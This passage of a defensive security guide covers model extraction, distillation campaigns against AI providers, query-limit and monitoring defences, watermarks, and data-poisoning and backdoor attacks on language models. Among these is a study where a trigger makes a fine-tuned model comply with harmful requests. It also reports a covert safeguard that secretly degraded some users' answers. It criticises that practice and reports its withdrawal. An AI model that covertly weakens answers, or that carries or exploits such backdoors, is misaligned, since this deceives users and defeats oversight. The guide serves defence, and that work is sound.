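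| OpenAI model | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | about $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting the layer from ada took fewer than 20 million queries. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the results. Carlini and colleagues deleted the data and did not extract the layer from the two larger models. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

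A single layer is a small part of such a model, and the researchers saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to recover the next one. Other published attacks have also recovered only pieces of language models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) gives prompts and the decoding algorithm, which picks each token from the scores, as examples. A team that runs a language model has more reason to worry about people copying the model's abilities than about people extracting its parts.

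### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a model without its owner's permission is extraction. Distillation requires only text from the interface.

Extraction can also start with a few thousand answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

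Companies disclosed much larger efforts in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and the attackers tried to make it print all of it, apparently to reproduce that reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said it spotted the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world.

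Anthropic followed eleven days later with accusations against three Chinese developers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with unrelated customers' requests.

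Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges, which a busy legitimate user could easily reach. A team looking at one account at a time might have seen nothing odd. Anthropic described the telltale sign as tens of thousands of similar prompts across accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

The campaigns also show how much an attacker can learn from text answers by choosing prompts well. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which makes better training material than the answer alone. Others had Claude grade work against a rubric so that its grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

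Anthropic said it had identified each developer with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It described this evidence but didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution or the totals.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over official interfaces, cloud providers and resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them.

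The advisory gives more names and model versions than earlier accusations, but its dates are inconsistent. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They can't have contributed to DeepSeek's R1, which was already public by then, but they could have contributed to a later version of its V3 model.

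### The replies, and how much distillation explains

Chinese officials have both denied the accusations and defended the practice. In April, after a White House memo made similar claims, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). The day after the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the US to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to its own technological strength (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, including by US companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

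DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, ABC News' source. Earlier, in July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, for its Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

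Xia's dates are open to question, because Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, is dated 9 June, which would leave five weeks. That is still very little time to build a frontier model from nothing, but it could be enough to add another model's answers to the last stages of training. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside researchers also objected that Kratsios had shown no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

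Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing systems. Complaining about it is awkward for American developers. As CyberScoop points out in *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, authors, artists and publishers are suing them for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission.

People who accept that the campaigns happened still disagree about how much they achieved. The US agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic wrote more cautiously that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on it. AsiaOne reported that a US official told Reuters distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor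 among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The published numbers measure only how much the companies collected, and nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the American answers, so we can't tell how much those answers helped. Billions of tokens add little to the trillions used to train a large model from scratch, but they are a lot of material for the later stages, where a model learns to reason through problems and use tools. The agencies mostly listed abilities from those later stages, so distillation could explain quick gains in coding or reasoning without explaining how the companies built the underlying models.

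Distillation doesn't remove the need for computing power. Uren notes that DeepSeek's V4 came out late because the company first tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's. *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that even Kratsios conceded in the April memo that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities and compete on price. The two sources who called distillation one factor among several are probably closer to the truth than the official who called it the main reason, but there is little evidence for either view.

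For a smaller company, the campaigns mainly change the estimate of what a rival might be willing to do. Google gives the example of a model tuned for financial analysis, which a competitor could query to build its own version.

### When extraction matters little

A model is worth copying only if that takes less money or effort than building it another way. A logistic regression trained on a public dataset takes minutes to rebuild, so a rival has no reason to copy it through the shop's service. The same can be true of bigger models. In the experiment with the Instagram-trained classifier, an attacker who already had labelled images would have gained two percentage points from about 130,000 queries. The estimated risk should be higher if the training data was expensive or impossible for others to collect, such as years of a bank's confirmed fraud cases.

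Cheap models can still be worth copying as a step towards evasion or towards reconstructing private training data.

If a model's weights are public, anyone can download them, so there is nothing left to extract. Several prominent US developers now build products on Chinese models with public weights, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. A team in that position can grade extraction of the base model as no risk and assess the extraction risk for what it has added.

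A final layer trained on top of a public model may be easier to steal than a model built from scratch. Suppose a team takes a public model that turns each document into 768 numbers, leaves it unchanged, and trains a logistic regression on those numbers to decide whether the document is confidential. An attacker who knows which public model the team used can compute the same numbers without querying the service. If the service returns exact probabilities, 769 queries are then enough to recover the regression's 768 weights and its intercept.

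## Choosing defences for the query interface

An attacker who wants those 769 answers needs an account, enough queries and an exact probability in each answer. The team controls all three, and changing them is usually easier than catching an extraction attack in progress. So it makes sense to review accounts and query limits first, then what each answer contains, and to add monitoring only if an outsider could still copy something valuable.

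### Accounts and query limits

Some models don't need to accept queries from outside users. If the shop's fraud model takes queries only from the shop's own checkout software, nobody else can send it chosen numbers or read its probabilities, and honest shoppers notice no difference. A shopper whose order is cancelled can still guess that the model labelled it "fraud", but has to place an order to learn each label.

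Where customers need direct access, verifying them makes each extra account harder to get. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A smaller provider could start by verifying the accounts it gives away or discounts. Verification takes up honest customers' time, requires them to give up some privacy, and shuts out people who lack the right documents. It also fails to stop the most determined buyers, judging by Lawfare's description of the trade in access to American models.

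In the estimate of Q / (A × r) days, verification limits A, the number of accounts, and a query limit sets r. Copying the fraud detector with 30 features takes about 1,550 queries if it returns only labels, so a cap of four a day would delay an attacker with one account for about a year. Against ten accounts, the same delay would require a cap of less than one query every two days, which few honest customers could accept. If the detector returns exact probabilities, even one query a day lets the attacker finish in a month.

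Query limits protect large models better than small ones. The best copy of the Instagram-trained classifier used about 130,000 answers. At 1,000 answers a day per account, collecting that many would take more than four months with one account, but less than two days with a hundred.

Past use is the best guide for setting the cap. A team can set it a little above what its heaviest ordinary customer needs, apply it to each customer's combined use across all access keys, and raise it for customers who explain why they need more. The cap also slows an attacker who is testing altered inputs for an evasion attack. It mostly affects honest customers whose work comes in bursts, such as a retailer before Christmas. A monthly cap inconveniences them less than a daily one and slows a long extraction attack about as much.

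### Returning less with each answer

The shop could also round the probabilities it returns. The attacker would send the same three queries and solve the same equations, but with less precise answers.

| What the service returns | Answers to the three queries | Intercept b | Weight w₁ | Weight w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three decimal places | 0.119, 0.269, 0.500 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Two decimal places | 0.12, 0.27, 0.50 | −1.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
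| One decimal place | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | −2.20 | 1.35 | 2.20 |

Rounding to two decimal places has almost no effect. Rounding to one makes the copy less accurate but doesn't prevent it. When the billing and delivery addresses match, the real model labels orders above $2,000 as fraud, while the copy's threshold is about $1,630, so only the copy would label an $1,800 order as fraud. An attacker who wants to avoid building a fraud model might accept that error, or send more queries to reduce it.

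Rounding also makes the output less precise for honest customers. Suppose a merchant multiplies the probability of fraud by the value of the order to decide which orders a person should check. Two $5,000 orders with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.14 have expected losses of $300 and $700. If the interface rounds both probabilities to 0.1, the merchant calculates an expected loss of $500 for each order.

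Returning only a label goes further, raising the attacker's work from three queries to around twenty and keeping the probabilities out of the copy. This is a real gain if customers pay for the probabilities, but not much help if the attacker wants to know which orders will pass, because the labels are enough for that. An attacker can still train a copy of a large neural network on labels, although each one carries less information than a full list of probabilities.

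Label-only answers also prevent customers from choosing their own threshold. A jeweller may want to check every order above 0.3, and a bookseller only those above 0.8. Bands such as "low", "medium" and "high" are a reasonable compromise. But if the shop publishes the probabilities at which the bands begin, an attacker who locates two of the boundaries can work out the weights as well.

Removing query options that nobody uses is a useful defence. BigML, for example, could have made its decision trees harder to copy by refusing inputs with blank features, without affecting customers who always fill in every feature.

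A provider has to return a language model's text, because the text is the product, but it can withhold the scores behind each token and the full reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Companies typically obscure that reasoning, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest users to trace a wrong answer to the step that went wrong.

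These reductions suit access grades 3 and 4. A small classifier should return labels or coarse bands by default, and exact probabilities only to customers who need them and have signed a contract.

### Watching for extraction

Google Threat Intelligence Group advises any organisation that offers a model as a service to monitor its traffic for signs of extraction. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the signs in the joint advisory on the distillation campaigns: usage that is unusual for an account's subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and similar timing and behaviour across groups of accounts.

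The text of a single query is a weaker sign of unauthorised distillation. Developers routinely ask a strong model to grade another model's answers, criticise a piece of reasoning or write practice data, and the Frontier Model Forum lists all of these as methods of unauthorised distillation. The Forum calls detection a significant technical challenge because of this overlap with ordinary use.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (October 2026) tested how much a provider can learn from queries alone if it can't link accounts by payment details or internet addresses. The data came from WildChat, a public log of real conversations with a chatbot. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from 98,331 internet addresses, treating each address as an account. The final test used 17 later weeks that had played no part in the design.

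The monitor turns each query into numbers that represent its topic and builds a profile for each account. Every week it compares the profiles with the previous four weeks' traffic and picks out the group of accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction. It raises an alarm if that group scores higher than almost any group in past weeks without a campaign. Khilar set the threshold to allow a false alarm in 1% of weeks, then added 50 simulated attacker accounts. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, and none sent more than an ordinary user would.

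The main simulated campaign sent mathematics questions from a published training set. The table gives results for three versions of the detector that differ in how they choose and score the suspicious group.

| What Khilar measured | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks in which it caught the mathematics campaign | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| False alarms in weeks without a campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
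| Weeks in which an honest group testing the model from ten accounts set it off | 87% | 97% | 100% |

Monitors that examined one account at a time caught this campaign in at most 1% of the development weeks, which is unsurprising because each account looked ordinary. The false-alarm rate was about twice the target, but a weekly check would still produce only about one false alarm a year.

The last row is the discouraging one because a customer who runs a standard mathematics test through ten accounts looks the same as somebody copying the model. The monitor detects a coordinated change of topic but cannot detect its purpose. An alarm therefore justifies having a person investigate, but is a poor reason to close accounts automatically.

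Khilar explains that ordinary users coordinate too. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week. Khilar also proves a limit on detection. If honest groups that behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share π of weeks, independently of other traffic, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if such groups appear in one week out of ten and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch at most 10% of campaign weeks.

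Scale is an even bigger problem for a large provider. The attackers made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in Khilar's main tests, but the same 50 attacking accounts would be only 0.05% of 100,000. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no detector caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low. A provider with a few hundred active accounts could use a monitor like this, but one with millions would need something better.

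The method can help an investigation that has already begun. When Khilar gave it 30% of a campaign's accounts, as a provider might have from payment records, it found 96–100% of the full set. That test assumed ideal thresholds and a known number of attackers, so a working system would do worse. Without any known accounts to start from, the first version's list of suspects on the development weeks was 94–100% correct but contained only 12–31% of the attackers.

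Monitoring may also reduce what an undetected attacker gains. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected, and campaigns that no detector caught produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily caught one did. This result comes from one very small model and one mathematics test, and the whole study used simulated campaigns and consumer chat rather than business traffic. However, Khilar recorded 184 predictions before running the experiments and published all of them, including the 74 that failed, which is a good reason to trust the negative findings.

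A team that wants to try this should first measure how much its honest users already coordinate. Khilar found that one measure of such coordination roughly doubled between two periods of the same log. The team should set thresholds from whole past weeks, because shuffling accounts or queries between weeks destroys the coordination that the monitor has to tolerate. It should also keep fixed copies of older data to check whether the thresholds have drifted.

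Monitoring needs little computing power, since a week's analysis took Khilar about 0.2 seconds on one graphics processor. The bigger drawbacks are the time reviewers spend and the loss of customers' privacy, because the provider has to keep the queries. Anthropic now requires business customers using its most capable models to let it keep all traffic for 30 days, which it says it will not use for training. A hospital or law firm might refuse such a condition. Monitoring suits grade 4 services, and grade 3 services where accounts are easy to get and the model is expensive to replace.

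### Altering suspect answers

Once a provider suspects an account, it can refuse its queries, send them to a weaker model or change the answers so that they make worse training data. A small change to a classifier's answers can make a copy much less accurate. If the shop returns 0.2 instead of 0.119 for the first of the three queries, the label is still "not fraud", but the attacker calculates b = −1.39, w₁ = 0.39 and w₂ = 1.39. When the addresses match, the copy passes orders up to about $3,600, while the real model stops them at $2,000. The service must give the same altered answer each time it receives the same input, or the attacker could repeat the query and average out the changes.

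An honest merchant who is wrongly suspected will expect to lose $1,000 to fraud on a $5,000 order, instead of about $600, and has no way to know that the number is wrong.

Model providers have begun to alter their models' answers anyway. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that can degrade the performance of a model trained on Gemini's answers. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation without harming legitimate customers. According to SecureWorld, the joint advisory recommends giving suspected distillers less thorough reasoning, different but still correct reasoning, or a varied style, without telling them. The agencies argue that an attacker who learned of the change could work around it, but they want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

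That exception assumes the provider can tell a distillation campaign from a large business customer or a benchmarking project. SecureWorld objects that behavioural rules get this distinction wrong. It adds that, now that the recommendation is public, any heavy user might reasonably wonder whether their own answers have been downgraded.

Arithmetic supports the objection. If an attacker holds 50 of 100,000 accounts, a rule that flags 90% of the attacker's accounts and 1% of the honest ones will flag 45 of the attacker's accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. More than 95% of the accounts that receive worse answers would therefore belong to honest customers.

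Anthropic saw some of the likely reaction three months before the advisory. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with several safeguards, including one against distillation. When a classifier flags a request as a distillation attempt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. Together, the safeguards that worked this way were triggered in under 5% of sessions. A separate safeguard, against using Fable to develop rival frontier models, was secret. In the original system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic listed methods such as rewriting the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

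Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics, including people usually sympathetic to the company, who objected that a user could get a deliberately weakened answer and never know. One called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised the next day and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), app users learn which model answered them. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason by default and can choose to have another model answer instead. The restriction itself remained. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their request is rejected or downgraded* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended it on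 commercial and national security grounds.

The episode shows that a hidden safeguard can damage trust among customers it never affected, even when it touches only a tiny share of traffic. It doesn't show whether secret alteration works against distillers, because the safeguard was not aimed at distillation. Most teams would do better to refuse openly or fall back to a weaker model, and to offer a quick appeal. Secret alteration is defensible only when the provider has strong evidence from outside the queries, such as payment records. Even then, it is unsuitable for services whose customers act on individual answers, such as fraud scores or medical results.

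### Marking outputs and models

The last group of defences helps an owner recognise a copy after somebody has made it. A text watermark does this by slightly biasing a language model's choice of words. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model leans towards one of them, the "green" half. Ordinary text should contain about 50% green tokens. If a text has n tokens, of which g are green, the owner calculates

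z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

A text of 200 tokens with 120 green ones has z = 2.8, which would happen by chance about once in 400 texts if the tokens were independent.

A model trained on enough watermarked text can learn a weaker form of the same preference for green tokens. The owner then needs a lot of the suspect model's output to detect it. If only 51.5% of the tokens are green, a sample of 200 is too small to show the preference, but 10,000 tokens give z = 3. Repeated phrases make the test less reliable, because their tokens aren't independent. The watermark also slightly constrains the wording that honest users receive. Code and short factual answers are hard to watermark, because often only one token is correct.

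The owner of a classifier can instead train it to give odd answers to a few secret inputs and later try those inputs on a suspected copy. If there are 20 secret inputs and an unrelated model would give each odd answer 5% of the time, its chance of matching eight or more is about three in a million. The owner is planting a backdoor in its own model, so the secret inputs must be ones no real customer would send.

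Such a mark would not protect the shop. Its attacker sends only three queries, so it almost certainly misses the secret inputs and never copies the odd answers. But if the shop sees the copy's weights, it will find that they match its own to several decimal places, which is very unlikely for an independently trained model. Owners of larger models can check whether a suspected copy makes the same mistakes as their own. That evidence is weaker if both models were trained on the same public data.

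A watermark is useful only if the owner can query the suspected copy and act on the result. Google's terms, for example, allow for takedowns and legal action against extraction. A company that can't realistically enforce its terms abroad would gain little from a watermark beyond knowing that its model had been copied.

### Defences for each access grade

The table assumes that a copy of the model would be worth something to the attacker. A team may reasonably adopt none of these defences, for example when the model is cheap to rebuild or its weights are already public. If customers need exact probabilities from a small model, the team should assume that an outsider can copy it, price the service accordingly, and make sure that nothing else depends on the model staying secret.

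| Access grade | Defences to start with | Add if the model is expensive to replace | When to buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no access | None at the interface; ordinary server security | Nothing | Always |
| 1: sees outputs for other people's inputs | Publish labels instead of scores | A watermark, if the outputs are long texts | The published outputs are few or carry little information |
| 2: sends inputs, sees no outputs | Check that later events, such as a cancelled order, don't reveal the answer | Nothing | The answer really is hidden |
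| 3: limited queries | Account verification, a cap per customer, labels or coarse bands | Monitoring across accounts; an ownership test | The model is cheap to rebuild |
| 4: unlimited queries | A cap, which turns this into grade 3; otherwise verification and reduced outputs | Monitoring with human review, open refusal or fallback, a watermark | The model is cheap to rebuild, or its weights are already public |
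| 5: downloads the weights | None at the interface; a licence | An ownership test, if the owner would enforce the licence | The owner is happy for people to copy it |

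## Estimating poisoning risk from where the training data came from

Customers' orders become training data, so a customer can change the shop's next fraud model even if the shop limits each customer to ten queries a day. The damage a customer can do depends on who can write to the data, how many examples one person can add, and who decides the labels.

### Who can write to each source

The worksheet grades each data source. To estimate risk from the grade, the team also needs to know what people with write access to that source can control.

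| Source | Worksheet grade | Who can write to it | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house records | 0, if outsiders really have no influence on them | Staff, and sometimes the people whose actions the records describe | Staff control everything; outsiders control their own actions |
| Contracted labelling | 1 | The contractor's workers | The label, and sometimes the example too |
| Customer submissions | 2 | Anyone who can become a customer | The example |
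| User feedback | 2 | Anyone with a rating or "not spam" button | The label |
| A public dataset | 3 | Its contributors, and whoever owns the websites it points to | The example, and sometimes the label |
| The open web | 4 | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment | Whatever the crawler collects |
| A pre-trained model | The highest grade among its own sources | Everyone who could write to those sources, and everyone who handled the file | The model's behaviour |

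User feedback needs particular care, because hostile users may be more active than satisfied ones. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, on Twitter and took it offline within a day after it posted abuse. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Many of the worst posts came from people telling Tay to repeat their words, so it is unclear how much of the abuse it had learned.

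### Strangers' data in a locked database

Suppose only two employees can edit the shop's database of past orders. This restriction stops other people from changing stored records, but it doesn't justify grade 0, because strangers create the records by placing orders. They also influence the labels if the shop marks an order "not fraud" when no cardholder disputes it within 90 days. Under that rule, anyone who orders with their own card and pays creates a training example labelled "not fraud".

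Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem in two other industries. Malware-detection companies train their models on files from threat-intelligence platforms, where anyone, including an attacker, can submit a file. Antivirus tools then label the files. In factories and power plants, cyberattack detectors often retrain on recent sensor readings because normal readings drift as equipment ages. An attacker who controls a sensor while those readings are being collected can make it produce readings like those of a planned attack, so the detector learns to treat them as normal.

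So the team should trace each kind of record back to the person or device that first produced it, and grade that source. The 2023 survey of practitioners suggests that this would change many answers, since about half of the datasets closed to outsiders contained some public data.

### Four kinds of poisoning

To see how poisoning works, suppose a very simple fraud model sorts orders into groups and blocks a new order as fraudulent if more than half of the past orders in its group were fraudulent. One group contains large orders sent to a particular parcel-forwarding warehouse. Of 100 past orders in that group, 60 were fraudulent, so the model blocks new ones.

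**Label flipping** means giving training examples the wrong labels. A dishonest worker at a labelling contractor could change ten of the 60 "fraud" labels to "not fraud". Only 50% of the group would then be labelled "fraud", and the model would let new orders through.

An attacker who can't change the labels can place 20 legitimate orders to the same warehouse instead. Those orders correctly receive the label "not fraud", and the fraudulent share falls to 60 out of 120. Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning. It takes twice as many examples here, but checking the labels wouldn't reveal it.

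**Indiscriminate damage** is an attempt to cause so many errors that people stop using the model. Flipping labels at random is a poor way to do this. If p is the true share of fraud in a group and the attacker flips each label with probability q, the expected share after the attack is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

For the warehouse group this is 0.6 − 0.2q, which falls to one half only when q is 0.5, so the attacker would have to flip half of the labels. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed only about 1% of the messages, though the attacker's messages were enormous. In both cases, the attacker never needs to use the finished model, because its errors affect ordinary users. The damage is also easy to notice, because the model's accuracy drops.

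**Targeted poisoning** changes the model's answers for a few chosen cases and leaves its other answers unchanged. Both attacks on the warehouse group are examples. A chosen case has to reach the model later, but the attacker doesn't always have to send it. A fraudster must place the fraudulent order, whereas someone who poisoned a spam filter to hide a competitor's bid can wait for the competitor to email it.

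To plant a **backdoor**, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples so that the model associates it with a particular answer. Suppose the attacker places ten honest orders with the gift message "Happy birthday, Aunt Maud", which no other customer uses. If the model learns to treat orders with that message as a separate group, it will let through a later fraudulent order with the same message, because all ten earlier orders were honest. The trigger can also be a physical object. Vassilev and colleagues mention experiments in which sunglasses or earrings triggered a backdoor in face recognition.

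| Attack | Must the attacker reach the model at the time of use? |
|---|---|
| Label flipping | Only if the attacker's aim requires it |
| Indiscriminate damage | No |
| Targeted poisoning | Only if nobody else will submit the chosen case |
| Backdoor | Usually, unless the trigger occurs naturally in other people's inputs |

If the shop collects another million honest orders without the gift message, the group with the message still contains ten orders and no fraud, so the extra data doesn't weaken the backdoor. Real models weigh many features at once, so the numbers will differ, but this property matters for large datasets.

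### Web-scale poisoning for $60

By 2023, hundreds of papers had studied what an attacker could do with poisoned data, but most assumed that the attacker could get it into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated two ways to get it there in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

One poisoning attack exploits the way people distribute large image datasets. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses with a caption for each image. Users must download the images from the original websites, and some of those sites' domain names have expired. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put different images at the listed addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, another such list, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

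Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no poisoned files. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. When they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) and kept the original captions, the trained model's label for a chosen picture changed in 60% of trials. They allowed up to $1,000 for domains for this simulation because the attack needs images with suitable captions.

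The second method is to make a malicious edit to a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Developers usually train on these periodic snapshots because the site forbids crawling its live pages. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there permanently. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, and the researchers could usually predict when it would reach each one to within about half an hour. Using records of past edits, and making none themselves, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the documents in English Wikipedia. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

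Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison two of the image datasets, and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted checks that let downloaders detect a changed image.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that means 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They studied pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text.

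They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of the results:

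perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the continuation and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The table shows the results for 250 poisoned documents. The last column gives approximate values from Anthropic's description of the charts.

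| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The attack still worked on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was less than a twentieth of the smallest model's. Results were almost identical across the four model sizes with 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

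Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. Here the trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker might infiltrate one, though researchers have studied this route less than the open web.

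Fine-tuning attacks can need very few poisoned examples. *PoisonForge* (2026) put ten into a fine-tuning set of about 1,000 to make models insert a chosen name into their answers to one kind of writing task. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models, and the name appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point, so those tests would not have revealed the attack.

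### Counting documents instead of percentages

If 250 documents are enough to poison both the 600-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter one, more training data brings no protection, and collecting it from more websites gives the attacker more places to put those documents. A developer could reasonably expect more data to make a model safer if an attack needed a fixed share of the training tokens. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to place about 7,000 documents to poison the smaller model and about 155,000 to poison the larger one, assuming documents of the same average length as in the study.

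A team should ask how many examples one outsider could add, and record the percentage of data that comes from the public only as background. A small percentage can still be many examples, since 1% of a million is 10,000.

The number of poisoned examples matters more for some models than for others. SpamBayes calculates word scores from proportions, so 101 dictionary messages do much less damage in a mailbox of a million than in one of 10,000. The number matters most for backdoors, because clean data rarely contains the trigger and so gives the model little evidence against associating it with the attacker's chosen output.

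Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, plus 500 poisoned images of 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and were all labelled 7. When the researchers added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model classified 9.8% of the images as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

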